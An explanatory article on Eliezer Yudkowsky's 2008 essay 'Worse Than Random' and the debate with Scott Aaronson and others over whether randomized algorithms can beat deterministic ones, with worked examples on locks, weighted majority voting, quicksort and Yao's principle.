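# "Worse Than Random": Yudkowsky's argument that randomness adds nothing to a well-designed algorithm

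## What Yudkowsky argued in 2008

*Worse Than Random* is an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and rationality. He published it on 11 November 2008 on Overcoming Bias, the blog he then shared with the economist Robin Hanson. Programmers often find that adding randomness improves an algorithm. Yudkowsky finds this very peculiar, though the conventional view does not. He argues that it can happen only when some step of the original algorithm does worse than a random choice would. A programmer who can see that a step is worse than random must know something about the problem, and that knowledge should yield a non-random method that beats both the original and the randomized version.

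A deterministic algorithm always takes the same steps on the same input. A randomized algorithm also uses random bits, the equivalent of coin flips, so two runs on the same input can differ. In practice, the bits usually come from a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic procedure that expands a short starting number (the seed) into a long string of bits that looks random. Derandomizing an algorithm means replacing it with a deterministic one that does the same job about as well or better.

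### Optimization in bits

The essay rests on a definition from two weeks earlier. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) Yudkowsky proposed to measure how well a process steers towards what it aims at. Rank every possible outcome by preference, count those at least as good as the one achieved, and compare that count with the total:

optimization in bits = log₂ (all outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

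An outcome in the best 1/4,096 of the range scores 12 bits, because 2¹² = 4,096. Blind choice needs 4,096 tries on average to find one that good, and about 10³⁰ tries to find a 100-bit outcome. Yudkowsky grants that this is true by definition but thinks people forget it, for instance in comic books where mutation is a source of power. Mutation alone is blind search, which is hopeless at 100 bits. Selection keeps the rare improvements and discards the rest, so he attributes evolution's trends to selection.

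The measure needs a baseline that describes what would happen with no optimizer at work. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review of such proposals, includes this baseline as an explicit default distribution. One reader in 2008 objected that the formula doesn't include the number of trials. This omission matters here because computer scientists mostly want to know how much work an algorithm needs.

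Yudkowsky argued that randomness has no power but can still help when the starting point is unusually bad. Someone standing in a lava pit, for example, does better to run blindly than to stand still. If the average state has a value of −10 and the current one −100, a random jump gains 90 on average.

### The lock

His main example is a pushbutton lock that takes four entries, each one of 20 numbers. That makes 20⁴ = 160,000 combinations, all equally likely at the start. An algorithm that repeatedly enters 0-0-0-0 opens one lock in 160,000. If it instead enters a random combination on each try, it opens the lock after 160,000 tries on average.

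So adding randomness helps enormously, but only because the lock's combination stays the same from one try to the next. Once 0-0-0-0 has failed, its chance of working is close to zero, and each of the other 159,999 combinations has a chance of 1 in 159,999. Entering 0-0-0-0 again is therefore worse than an average guess. Yudkowsky checks this diagnosis by imagining a lock that changes its combination every second. Repeating 0-0-0-0 on that lock works as well as guessing at random, because an earlier failure no longer makes the combination less likely to work.

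Random guessing uses only part of this knowledge, since it can repeat combinations that have already failed. After 160,000 random guesses, the chance that the lock is still shut is (1 − 1/160,000)^160,000, or about 37%. An algorithm that tries the combinations in order (0-0-0-0, 0-0-0-1, 0-0-0-2, ...) needs about 80,000 tries on average and 160,000 at most. Any other sequence without repeats, including a shuffled one, does equally well, because the whole gain comes from never retrying a failed combination.

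With a different lock, searching in order is much slower than guessing at random. Cheap combination dials often open when each number is within two of the right one. Suppose such a dial has 50 numbers and a combination has three of them. Then 125 of the 125,000 combinations will open the lock, so random guessing takes about 1,000 tries. Going through the list in order takes more than 50,000 on average, because the search spends 2,500 tries on each first number before moving to the next. Someone who knows about the tolerance can step by fives instead, which leaves 1,000 combinations to try and takes about 500 tries on average.

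Someone who does not know about the tolerance would do far better with random guesses than with the list, without ever learning why. A reader extended the point with a lock whose four-digit code advances by 2,571 after every failed try, unknown to the person trying to open it. Counting upwards from 0000 opens the lock only if its starting code ends in zero, which is true of a tenth of such locks. Random guessing opens all of them eventually. The reader also supposed that repeating one guess must fail, but it always works within 10,000 tries, because 2,571 has no factor in common with 10,000 and the code therefore passes through every value. That makes it the best of the three methods here, though it looked the stupidest on the first lock. Yudkowsky's principle holds up, in that a deterministic method wins, but only a person who knows the rule could pick that method on purpose. Random guessing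 gives decent results without that knowledge.

### Noise in neural networks

Neural networks are programs that adjust many numerical weights until they fit a set of examples, and some training methods for them work better with simulated noise in the artificial neurons. Yudkowsky suspects that the noise is compensating for overfitting, which means fitting the examples so closely that the network fails on new ones. A network without noise that is trained on the coin flips HTTTHHTTH may in effect learn that this coin always produces HTTTHHTTH. Noisy neurons cannot match the sequence exactly, so training leads to a simpler hypothesis, that the coin lands either way at random. Yudkowsky argues that this is an improvement only because the programmers knew beforehand that the simpler kind of hypothesis is more often true.

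He then invents a simple case to show the fault. A network sees cards, 70% blue and 30% red in random order, and must state the probability that the next one is blue. The scoring rewards honest estimates, so the right answer is 70%. After 100 cards the network answers 90%, because each card shifts its weights too far. The programmer decides instead that the input is unrealistically clean and shuffles in random cards, half of them blue and half red. Adding one random card for every real one lowers the share of blue from 70% to 60%, which lowers the network's answer too. The programmer adjusts the number of random cards until the answer is 70%, and almost the same number also works for mixes of 60% and 80%.

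Yudkowsky thinks two errors are partly cancelling, though the result looks like the discovery of a correct noise level. If the cards came in a pattern of seven blue and then three red, the added cards would also blur it, and the network might never learn it. Smaller training steps would fix the fault and leave the data clean. He calls the example extremely oversimplified, and it can't show what noise does in a real network, which researchers later tested by experiment.

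He then claims more broadly that adding noise to one's senses can only reduce the information they carry about the world. This is wrong as a general claim, as a commenter called Caledonian immediately pointed out. Many detectors register nothing below a certain threshold, and noise added before the threshold is applied can sometimes push a faint signal over it. Engineers and biologists call this effect stochastic resonance.

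An instrument that rounds to the nearest whole number will read 0 every time it measures a steady value of 0.3. Adding random noise between −0.5 and +0.5 before each reading makes it read 1 in 30% of cases, so the average over many readings comes to 0.3. The noise has made the readings more informative. Another reader defended the principle by replying that known offsets work better than random ones. Ten evenly spaced offsets from −0.45 to +0.45 give exactly three readings of 1, so the average is 0.3, whereas the average with ten random offsets would typically miss by about 0.14. The rounding was the stupid step, and someone who knows about it can correct for it better than by adding noise.

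### Hill-climbing

Search methods seem harder for the argument to account for, because many of them use randomness openly. Hill-climbing looks for a good solution by starting at some point, examining its neighbours and moving to a better one. It works only when good points tend to have good neighbours. Yudkowsky divides such an algorithm into a part that exploits this regularity and a part that reflects remaining ignorance. For example, if four neighbours have fitness scores of 60, 55, 52 and 40, a formula might give them an 80%, 10%, 9% and 1% chance of being chosen. A pseudorandom generator from a standard library then picks one.

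When the search goes badly, the programmer changes the formula rather than looking for a purer source of randomness, such as a device that measures thermal noise. A very poor random number generator can do harm, for instance by always sending the search in the same direction, but above a modest standard, better noise doesn't improve the search. This seems to be the essay's most persuasive observation, and anyone who has tuned such a program can confirm it.

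The argument is weaker on what should replace the random draw. A purely greedy version of hill-climbing, which always takes the best neighbour, gets stuck on a local maximum, a point better than everything near it but not the best overall. The common remedy is to restart from random points many times and keep the best result. Yudkowsky rightly says that a random restart is less stupid than searching round the same peak again, but he offers no deterministic way of choosing restarts that would do better. One reader, speaking for physical scientists, complained that for badly behaved problems nobody had found a derandomized method superior to simulated annealing, a relative of hill-climbing that sometimes accepts a worse neighbour.

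### The principle and its two exceptions

Near the end of *Worse Than Random*, Yudkowsky states the general principle that if someone knows a particular unrandomized algorithm is unusually stupid for a problem, so that a randomized one looks wiser, they should be able to "use the same knowledge to produce a superior derandomized algorithm". This is narrower than the accompanying slogan that "randomness hath no power", because it applies only when someone knows of a specific defect, and it has two exceptions.

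The first is an intelligent opponent. Yudkowsky mentioned cryptography, and the next day, in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (2008), he worked through rock-paper-scissors against a smarter player who knows exactly how the other player chooses moves. Any predictable method loses, but random play wins a third of the time and loses a third of the time, whatever the opponent does. A series of moves that is good when it comes from a quantum noise source would be bad if it came from a rule the opponent can run. He denied that the noise makes the random player any cleverer, since that player never does better than average and only stops the opponent's intelligence from having any effect.

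The other exception is when using everything one knows may take more computing than it saves. A pseudorandom method that needs little computing is then the sensible choice. A reader gave the example of a script that saved web pages from an alphabetical list, one every 20 seconds. New addresses arrived so fast that those beginning with x or z might never be saved. Picking at random fixed this. Skipping any site the script had visited recently would have been fairer still, but the script would then have needed a memory that survived crashes, perhaps five or six more lines of code, and its owner didn't think the gain was worth it.

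Yudkowsky concedes in passing that the practical exceptions are "very common". *[SEQ RERUN] Worse Than Random* reprinted the LessWrong wiki's summary in 2012. That summary includes the principle but omits both exceptions, and several replies bring up adversaries.

### Jaynes and the neighbouring essays

Yudkowsky acknowledged that the view was not new. E. T. Jaynes, a physicist at Washington University who treated probability theory as an extension of logic, had already written that for any randomized method there seems to be a nonrandomized one that "delivers better performance but requires more thought". Jaynes's version has the merit of stating the drawback. Jaynes (1995) titled one section of *Probability Theory* "The Folly of Randomization". He died in 1998 with the book unfinished, but the manuscript was already online and, according to American Scientist's *Honesty in Inference*, had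 a cult following.

In Yudkowsky's series, the essay comes between two others that make related points about ignorance. *Selling Nonapples*, from 13 November 2008, criticizes the design approach of the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who built robots from many small reflexes with no central model or plan. Yudkowsky objects that "not synchronous" and "not centralized" don't specify a design, just as "nonapples" doesn't specify a product to sell. A designer who removes one structure has to replace it with another. He contrasts Brooks with Sebastian Thrun, whose programming language had built-in probability distributions and who wrote the program for a mail-delivery robot in 137 lines. By this reasoning, using randomness also leaves a design decision unmade.

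The day before *Worse Than Random*, Yudkowsky (2008) published *Lawful Uncertainty*, which discusses people instead of programs. It describes experiments from the late 1950s and early 1960s in which psychologists asked subjects to predict the colour of the next card when 70% were blue and the order was random. Guessing blue every time is right 70% of the time, but subjects tended to mix their guesses. In one experiment, subjects earned a nickel for each correct answer over a thousand trials and chose the more common event 76% of the time. Guessing blue that often when 70% of the cards are blue is right about 60% of the time. Someone who guesses blue with probability *q* is right with probability 0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*), or 0.3 + 0.4*q*, which is highest when *q* is 1.

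### The convexity argument

A commenter called Nominull pointed out beneath that essay that the card game is an example of a general principle. Yudkowsky replied that he had never heard the point put "quite so sharply", and he quoted the comment two days later.

Fix a randomized algorithm's random bits in advance and it becomes a deterministic one. A randomized algorithm is therefore a lottery over deterministic strategies. Write *P*(*x*) for the probability of input *x*, *u*(*d*, *x*) for the payoff of strategy *d* on that input, and *q*(*d*) for the probability that the lottery picks *d*. Then:

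*U*(*d*) = Σₓ *P*(*x*) *u*(*d*, *x*)

*U*(*q*) = Σ_d *q*(*d*) *U*(*d*) ≤ max_d *U*(*d*)

The first line is the average payoff of one strategy, and the second is the rule that an average of such numbers cannot exceed the largest of them. On the 160,000-combination lock, random guessing amounts to picking at random from every possible sequence of guesses, from trying 0-0-0-0 every time to trying each combination once in order. Random guessing takes 160,000 tries on average, while the best sequences average 80,000.

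Because the sign is "at most", the argument shows only that some deterministic strategy is at least as good as the random one. Yudkowsky's word "superior" goes further than that. A reader illustrated the difference with a betting game in which a coin can land heads, tails or, rarely, on its edge. Betting at random on heads or tails does much better than always betting on the edge, but always betting on heads does only as well as the random bet. The philosophy paper *Why Be Random?* observes that when the best options tie, decision theory accepts any way of choosing between them, random or not.

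The argument also depends on three assumptions. One is a fixed distribution *P* over inputs. Someone who wants a guarantee for every input has no single number *U*(*d*) to maximize, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and others objected most strongly on this point.

It also assumes that the environment responds only to the algorithm's output. Nominull stated this condition himself, using rock-paper-scissors as the example. A later reader's puzzle shows how the algebra fails without it. Someone makes an exact copy of you and asks each of you, separately, to say "zero" or "one". Each of you gets $10 if your answers differ. Any deterministic rule makes you both give the same answer, so it earns nothing. If each of you says "zero" with probability *p*, your answers differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at one half when *p* = ½. The payoff is no longer a plain average over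 strategies, because the same algorithm controls two players who randomize independently.

Finally, the argument proves that a best strategy exists without showing how to find it or accounting for the work of finding it. This hardly matters for the lock, since anyone can count upwards. But an algorithm that uses 1,000 random bits chooses at random among as many as 2¹⁰⁰⁰ deterministic strategies, far too many to check one by one.

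## The test case: combining the predictions of experts

Yudkowsky's follow-up, *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, published on 12 November 2008, examines an apparent counterexample to his argument. Weighted majority voting is a standard machine-learning method for combining yes-or-no predictions from several sources. It has a deterministic version and a randomized one, and the randomized version has a smaller proven upper bound on its mistakes. Yudkowsky accepts the algebra and looks for a catch in its assumptions. He wanted to persuade readers that a catch must exist even when they can't find it, much as a physicist distrusts a perpetual motion machine without inspecting every gear.

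This is a good test case because both proofs are short enough to check in full. Yudkowsky took them from Blum's survey *On-Line Algorithms in Machine Learning*, which presents the two versions side by side. Littlestone and Warmuth introduced the method in 1989.

### How the voting works

Each morning *n* experts predict whether it will rain, and the algorithm then makes its own yes-or-no prediction. The experts may be people or programs. They need not be accurate or err independently, and the weather can follow any pattern. No method can guarantee being right often under those conditions, so the goal is to avoid making many more mistakes than the best expert, whom nobody can identify until the end.

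The deterministic version works like this:

1. Give every expert a weight of 1.
2. Add up the weights of the experts who predict rain and of those who predict none, and give the answer of the heavier side.
3. After learning the outcome, halve the weight of every expert who was wrong, and go back to step 2.

An expert with ten mistakes therefore has a weight of 1/1,024. An unweighted vote would fail badly if most of the experts were wrong every day and one was always right.

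The randomized version changes only step 2. It treats the weights as probabilities, so if three quarters of the weight is on rain, it has a 75% chance of predicting rain.

### The two bounds

Write *W* for the total weight, which starts at *n*. Suppose the deterministic version has made *M* mistakes and the best expert *m*. Whenever the algorithm is wrong, at least half the weight was on the wrong side, and halving that part removes at least a quarter of the total. The best expert still has a weight of (1/2)^*m*, and the total can't be less than that. So:

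(1/2)^*m* ≤ *W* ≤ *n* (3/4)^*M*

Taking logarithms gives *M* log₂(4/3) ≤ *m* + log₂ *n*, and therefore:

*M* ≤ 2.41 (*m* + log₂ *n*)

For the randomized version, write *F*ₜ for the share of the weight that is on the wrong side in round *t*. This is also the chance that the algorithm errs in that round, so the expected number of mistakes, *E*, is the sum of all the *F*ₜ. Halving the wrong part multiplies the total weight by 1 − *F*ₜ/2. As Charikar (2013) does in *Learning from Experts*, one can replace that factor with *e* to the power −*F*ₜ/2, which is never smaller:

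(1/2)^*m* ≤ *W* ≤ *n* *e*^(−*E*/2)

*E* ≤ 2*m* ln 2 + 2 ln *n* ≈ 1.39*m* + 2 ln *n*

With 16 experts, the best of whom makes 10 mistakes, the deterministic limit is 2.41 × 14, or about 34, and the randomized limit is 13.9 + 5.5, or about 19.

The difference comes from rounds in which experts holding slightly more than half the weight are wrong. The deterministic version then always makes a mistake, and the total weight falls by only about a quarter. For the same fall in weight, the randomized version makes a mistake only about half the time. Blum says that randomizing "dilutes the worst case".

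### Yudkowsky's diagnosis

Yudkowsky first rules out two explanations for the gain. Random predictions sometimes help by making an algorithm explore, but here the algorithm gets the same feedback and updates its weights in the same way whatever it predicts. The gain also doesn't depend on having experts who are worse than chance, since both proofs would hold unchanged if every expert were right at least 60% of the time. He finds the gain puzzling because the randomized version resembles the people who guessed blue on only some of the cards when blue was always the better bet.

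Yudkowsky answers that the deterministic bound describes the worst case, an environment that works against the algorithm. The algorithm reaches the bound only if all its mistakes come when the weight is split almost evenly and all its correct predictions come when no expert is wrong, so that it learns nothing from them. To arrange this, someone would have to fit the data to the exact weights at every step. Such an environment can work out a deterministic prediction in advance, but the proof for the randomized version assumes that it cannot predict the random draw.

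He compares this to his rock-paper-scissors example, in which random play looks good only because the opponent can beat every predictable rule. In a thought experiment that makes the same point about the algorithm, a string of random bits from a quantum device is recorded and copied. The randomized version uses one copy to make its predictions, and an adversary who picks the outcomes gets the other. The predictions come from the same source as before, but the better bound no longer holds because the adversary knows each prediction in advance. Yudkowsky concludes that the randomized version never predicted any better, since the proof had "arbitrarily declared" that the adversary could foresee one algorithm's predictions and not the other's.

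The thought experiment is correct. Theorists call an opponent who knows the random bits an adaptive offline adversary, and randomization doesn't help against one. But "arbitrarily" seems too strong. Anyone with a copy of a deterministic program can run it ahead of time to learn what it will predict, but reading a randomized program doesn't reveal a coin flip that hasn't happened yet. Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012) point out in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method* that a guarantee of this kind holds even against an opponent who knows the exact probabilities in every round. Only the draw has to stay hidden until the opponent has fixed the outcome.

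### Ordinary data

Most data doesn't come from an opponent, so Yudkowsky predicted that the deterministic version would do better on real problems, provided that some of the experts beat chance.

It is easy to work out when this is true. Suppose that a share *q* of the weight is on the heavier side, and that this side is right with probability *r*. The deterministic version is then right with probability *r*, and the randomized version with probability *qr* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*). The deterministic version's advantage is:

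*r* − [*qr* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*)] = (1 − *q*)(2*r* − 1)

So the deterministic version does better whenever the heavier side is right more than half the time. If *q* and *r* are both 75%, the deterministic version is right 75% of the time and the randomized version 62.5%.

A commenter on the post ran a few simulations, and the randomized version did do worse on average. The commenter gave no figures and assumed that each expert's errors were independent of the other experts' errors and of that expert's own earlier ones. Independence helps a vote a great deal, because separate errors tend to cancel. If 101 independent experts are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time while their weights are still equal. The randomized version amounts to following one expert picked at random, so it is right only 60% of the time.

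In the same simulations, both versions did far better than their bounds but rather worse than a vote with the best possible weights. For independent experts, the best weight for someone who is right with probability *p* is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so an expert who is right 90% of the time should count for more than five who are right 60% of the time combined. Repeated halving ends up putting nearly all the weight on the single best expert, so it makes little use of the others' predictions.

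*Online Learning with Experts* (Sauerwald, 2022), written for a Cambridge course, tests the deterministic version on similar random data. Other techniques, such as naive Bayes or neural networks, work much better on such data, and Sauerwald tells students that the point of the algorithm is its strong worst-case guarantee. Yudkowsky's prediction therefore seems right, but it holds most clearly on data where neither version is a good choice.

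### Whether a better proof could close the gap

Yudkowsky also argues that comparing the algorithms by their upper bounds was suspect, because an upper bound limits how many errors an algorithm can make but doesn't show how many it will make. Suppose someone proves that algorithm X makes at most 1,000 errors and algorithm Y at most 100. A sharper proof might later lower X's bound to 90, and in practice both algorithms might make 8 errors.

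This is logically right, and researchers have improved on the figure of 2.41. One way is to punish mistakes less severely. With 16 experts, the best of whom makes 1,000 mistakes, cutting weights by a quarter instead of a half lowers the deterministic limit from about 2,420 to 2,180 and the randomized limit from about 1,390 to 1,160. Schapire and Dudík (2003), in *Foundations of Machine Learning*, show that as the penalty gets milder, the number multiplying *m* falls towards 2 for the deterministic version and towards 1 for the randomized version, though the part of the limit that depends on the number of experts rises for both. Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues (1994), in *On-line Prediction and Conversion Strategies*, found a deterministic weighting based on sums of binomials that has a better worst-case bound than any version that multiplies weights by a fixed factor.

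Another commenter on the post observed that settling the matter requires showing how many mistakes a deterministic predictor can be forced to make. The standard proof needs only two experts who always disagree. Before each round, an adversary runs the deterministic predictor to see its answer, then makes the opposite happen. After 20 rounds the predictor has made 20 mistakes. Exactly one expert is wrong in each round, so the two make 20 mistakes between them, and the better one makes at most 10. The randomized bound for two experts and *m* = 10 is 13.9 + 1.4, or about 15.

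A better proof can't close this gap, because the argument applies to every deterministic predictor that must answer yes or no. *Multiplicative Weight Update* (尹, 刘 and 栗, 2025), a lecture at Nanjing University, gives the general result that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee fewer than about twice the best expert's mistakes over a long run, no matter how many extra mistakes it is allowed for a given number of experts. The convexity argument doesn't contradict this, because it needs a fixed distribution over inputs and here the input depends on the predictor.

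Sauerwald gives a four-round example with weights that halve after a mistake. When the weights are equal, the deterministic version follows the first expert.

| Round | Weights before the round | Who is wrong | Deterministic version | Randomized version's chance of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 1 | first expert | wrong | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/2 and 1 | second expert | wrong | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1/2 and 1/2 | first expert | wrong | 1/2 |
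| 4 | 1/4 and 1/2 | second expert | wrong | 2/3 |

The deterministic version makes 4 mistakes, and the randomized version makes 7/3 on average. If the pattern continues through round 20, the totals are 20 and about 11.7.

Several readers objected that the two bounds aren't comparable, because one covers every possible run and the other is an average over coin flips. They're right that the randomized version could also be wrong every time, but the chance of that over these 20 rounds is (1/2 × 2/3)^10, or 1 in 59,049.

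The example also helps with Yudkowsky's puzzle about experts who are right 60% of the time. If we add one round in which both experts are right after every four disagreements, each expert is right 60% of the time, but the deterministic version is right only 20% of the time and the randomized version about 53%. The deterministic version easily beat the randomized one with the 101 independent experts, although they were individually no more accurate than these two. The result depends on how often the side with more weight is right, which depends on the pattern of the experts' errors as well as their number.

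### Stating a probability instead

The adversary in this proof wins because the predictor has to commit to yes or no. In *How to Use Expert Advice*, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues (1997) let the predictor state a probability instead. They count rain as 1 and no rain as 0, and the penalty is the distance between the stated probability and the outcome. The penalty for a 70% forecast is therefore 0.3 if it rains and 0.7 if it doesn't. These penalties equal the chances of being wrong for someone who tosses a biased coin and predicts rain 70% of the time.

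So a deterministic predictor can state the share of the weight that is on rain. Its penalty in each round is *F*ₜ, the same as the randomized version's chance of a mistake, and its total penalty is at most 1.39*m* + 2 ln *n*. In Sauerwald's four rounds, its total penalty would be 7/3. It uses no random bits that an adversary could copy, and the guarantee holds even if the adversary knows every forecast in advance.

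This supports Yudkowsky's view that the noise adds no intelligence of its own. The protection comes from hedging, and tossing a coin is a way to hedge when the answer must be yes or no. Mohri, in *Advanced Machine Learning*, likewise gives two ways to get a better guarantee than the deterministic version has under right-or-wrong scoring. These are to randomize or to use a convex loss, under which the penalty for a compromise between two predictions is never more than the average of their separate penalties.

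The hedged forecast shares the randomized version's weakness on ordinary data. If the heavier side has 75% of the weight and is right 75% of the time, forecasting 75% for that side gives an average loss of 0.375 per round, while forecasting 100% gives 0.25.

Some decisions don't allow a compromise. Blum gives the example of an operating system that has to choose between several rules for managing its memory. It can't run 70% of one rule and 30% of another, but it can pick one at random according to the weights. If it instead uses a deterministic method to pick a rule from past results, an adversary can make the chosen rule fail each time while all the others succeed. With 16 rules, the system would then fail in all of 160 rounds, although the best rule would have failed at most 10 times. The limit for the randomized method is still about 19 failures.

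## Why computer scientists say randomness helps

Scott Aaronson, who studies what computers can do efficiently, replied to Yudkowsky in the comments on *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*. He agreed that randomness provably never helps once the probability distribution over inputs is fixed, and gave the convexity argument as the reason. He disagreed about algorithms that must perform well on every possible input. In that case, he said, random bits provably save work for some problems.

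### Looking for a one

His first example was a string of *n* bits in which either a third or two thirds are ones. A deterministic method may have to look at 2*n*/3 + 1 bits to find out which. A random sample of a fixed size will probably give the right answer however long the string is. A commenter called Don Geddis objected that this changed the standard, because the deterministic method had to be certain and the random one only probably right.

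Aaronson replied with a problem in which both methods are always right. Exactly *n*/4 of the bits are 1s, all in the left half or all in the right half. The task is to say which half, so finding a single 1 is enough to answer.

Suppose the string has 1,000,000 bits. If a deterministic method finds only zeros in its first 250,000 looks, each half still has at least 250,000 unseen places, so the ones could be in either half. On some strings it therefore needs at least 250,001 looks, which is *n*/4 + 1. A method that checks random places has a 1 in 4 chance of finding a one each time, so it needs 4 looks on average. (Aaronson first said 2, until a commenter called Will pointed out that the chance was a quarter, not a half.) The average is the same for every string that fits the description, including one designed by someone who has read the program.

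Geddis still objected that 250,001 is a maximum and 4 is an average. Other readers made a similar objection to the expert bounds. He was right that a random search can be unlucky. If it never looks in the same place twice and counts the zeros in each half, it can take up to 500,001 looks, but the chance of needing more than 50 is less than one in a million.

Another commenter showed that the gap remains even if running times aren't averaged. Suppose each method only has to be right two thirds of the time on every string. A deterministic method always gives the same answer to the same string, so it must be right every time and still needs 250,001 looks. A random search can stop after four looks, because by then it has a 68% chance of having found a one.

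If the ones are scattered at random within their half, a program that follows a fixed order, taking one bit from each half in turn, needs about 3.5 looks on average. This is slightly fewer than the random search needs, because the program never checks the empty half several times in a row. The table gives the average number of looks for both methods.

| Who chooses the string of 1,000,000 bits | Random places | Fixed order, alternating halves |
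|---|---|---|
| Nobody: the ones are scattered at random | 4 | 3.5 |
| Someone who knows the program but not its random bits | 4 | 500,001 |
| Someone who also has a copy of the random bits | about 500,000 | 500,001 |

Yudkowsky's argument is about the top row and Aaronson's about the middle one. The bottom row covers Yudkowsky's thought experiment with the copied quantum bits.

### Yao's principle

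In 1977 the computer scientist Andrew Yao proved a result that connects the two positions. Write *R* for a randomized algorithm, *D* for a deterministic one, *x* for an input and *P* for a distribution over inputs. Then:

min_R max_x E[cost(*R*, *x*)] = max_P min_D E_P[cost(*D*, *x*)]

The left side is the average running time of the best randomized algorithm on its worst input. The right side is the average running time of the best deterministic algorithm when the inputs follow the hardest distribution and the programmer knows what it is.

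For the string problem, both sides equal about 3.5 looks on average. A randomized program achieves this by tossing a coin to decide which half to start with, then alternating between the halves and looking at a random place each time. The hardest distribution scatters the ones at random, and a program that alternates between the halves in a fixed order also needs about 3.5 looks on average against it.

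So a programmer who knows the distribution loses nothing by giving up randomness, even if that distribution is the hardest one. The randomized program achieves the same average on every string without anyone knowing the distribution. Which distribution is hardest also depends on how much error the task allows. *A New Minimax Theorem for Randomized Algorithms* (2020) points out that a distribution may be hard for algorithms that must usually be right but trivial for algorithms that only have to do slightly better than a coin flip. The paper shows how to get a distribution that is hard at every level of allowed error.

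### What "worst case" means

Yudkowsky objected to the phrase "worst case", not to the mathematics. He wanted to replace the phrase with a description of an "adversarial superintelligence" that can read everything in the algorithm except the bits labelled random. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the research institute Yudkowsky had co-founded, reprinted the exchange in *Can noise have power?* (2014). There, Yudkowsky said he knew the phrase was standard but thought it deceptive in a debate about whether randomness helps.

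Aaronson accepted the description and called theoretical computer science "mathematicized paranoia". He said theorists assume an enemy, without literally believing in one, because they don't claim to know which distribution the inputs will follow, and an algorithm that works on every input works under any distribution. He treats his own random bits differently because he sees no obvious way for the input to depend on them. The program can generate them after the input has arrived.

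Yudkowsky answered that real environments contain correlations and structure, and that people who know their probability distribution should use it. He thought preparing for the worst case when nothing is hostile made even less sense than treating the world as thermal noise. More cautiously, he claimed that an environment too regular to pass for random probably has enough structure to be worth exploiting. He said he expected this from his theory, not from career experience. Aaronson replied that knowing the distribution was "an enormous 'once'", since programmers usually have very little idea what a typical input will be.

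Aaronson seems to have the stronger argument, because an ordinary input can be as bad as a hostile one. Suppose the file happens to list the zeros before the ones within each half, and the fixed order starts at the beginning of each half. The program will then take 500,001 looks, although nobody arranged the file to defeat it. A programmer who foresees this can start from the other end, but another file may list the ones first.

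### Modular software

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, took Aaronson's side in *The Power of Noise* (2014). He accepted the convexity argument but objected that software built on a known distribution of inputs would be badly designed.

Engineers build programs from reusable components. Each component has a contract stating which inputs it accepts and what it does with them. A contract might require a list of whole numbers, which is easy to check, but if it requires 5% of all inputs to be of one kind and 7% of another, no single input can show whether the requirement is met. Such a requirement also spreads to the programs that call the component. If a shop's website calls a search function that calls a sorting routine, and the routine requires a certain mix of lists, the search function and probably the website must control what they pass on. A component that works on every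 input imposes no such conditions.

Quicksort, a common sorting method, picks one item as a pivot, puts smaller items on one side and larger ones on the other, and then sorts each side in the same way. If the program always uses the first item as the pivot, a list of 1,000 items in random order takes about 11,000 comparisons, but an already sorted list takes 499,500, because each pivot separates only itself from the rest. If the program picks its pivots at random, any list of 1,000 different items takes about 11,000 comparisons on average.

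Some commenters replied that quicksort does not break a contract on a sorted list, since it still gives the right answer. Others said that a component that suddenly runs 45 times slower can make the system around it fail. That is a fair answer, but Steinhardt's argument supports guarantees for every input more than it supports randomness. Merge sort, which is deterministic, never needs more than about 10,000 comparisons for 1,000 items. Randomness matters to the argument when no deterministic method offers a comparable guarantee, as in Aaronson's string problem.

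Another commenter asked when Steinhardt would ever reject a pseudorandom generator as not random enough, if there was no intelligent opponent and the generator wasn't one of the crude old ones. Since a zero has the same effect on the program wherever it came from, the commenter wanted an explanation of the program that didn't depend on the source of its bits. Someone else conceded that there was no known practical case where such a generator falls short, but said that the proofs still have to assume true randomness because nobody can trace how each pseudorandom bit will interact with each input.

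A program with a pseudorandom generator and a fixed seed is deterministic, so there must be some string on which it needs at least 250,001 looks. An ordinary file is unlikely to contain that string. The reply therefore defends deterministic programs well, but it doesn't support Yudkowsky's advice to exploit what one knows, because this program works by ignoring any pattern in the file.

### Whether a prior can settle it

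Yudkowsky could say that people always have some expectations about their inputs, so they should turn those expectations into a prior and design the best deterministic algorithm for that prior. In 2008, commenters Peter de Blanc and Wei Dai argued that a reasonable prior can itself give a reason to randomize.

Their prior favours simple inputs. It gives each input *x* a weight of 2^(−*K*(*x*)), where the complexity *K*(*x*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints *x*. A list of 1,000 items in order gets a relatively large weight because a very short program can print it. If all orders were equally likely, its probability would be 1 in 1,000!, or about 1 in 10^2,567.

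De Blanc argued that every short deterministic algorithm has a worst input that is also easy to describe, such as "the list of 1,000 items on which this algorithm is slowest". The description is only slightly longer than the algorithm, so the input's probability isn't negligible. Shuffling the list with truly random bits removes the short description. Wei Dai extended the argument to deterministic algorithms in general and listed three responses: add randomness, redesign the algorithm so that no input is especially bad, or show that removing the risk isn't worth the resources. He favoured randomness because it usually takes few resources.

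Li and Vitanyi (1992), in *Average case complexity under the universal distribution equals worst-case complexity*, had already proved a theorem to this effect, also using quicksort as an example. Let *T*(*n*) be an algorithm's longest running time on inputs of length *n*. Under the simplicity prior, the worst input of that length has at least a share 1/*c* of the total weight of all inputs of length *n*, where *c* does not depend on *n*. Therefore:

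*T*(*n*)/*c* ≤ average running time ≤ *T*(*n*)

The average running time under this prior grows as fast as the worst case, so quicksort with a fixed pivot rule takes time proportional to *n*² on average.

The argument's weakness is the constant *c*, which roughly doubles with every extra bit needed to describe the worst inputs. If the description takes 10 bits, *c* is about 1,000. Quicksort needs about 25 million comparisons to sort a million items in random order, and 500 billion if they are already sorted. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a sorted list raises the average to about 525 million, 21 times as many. If the description takes 100 bits, *c* is about 10³⁰ and the bad lists add almost nothing to the average. So the argument is strong for sorted lists, which are common, and weak for worst inputs that take a long program to describe. It is somewhat stronger for those inputs if the worst case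 is exponential, since 2²⁰⁰ steps divided by 10³⁰ is still more than 10³⁰.

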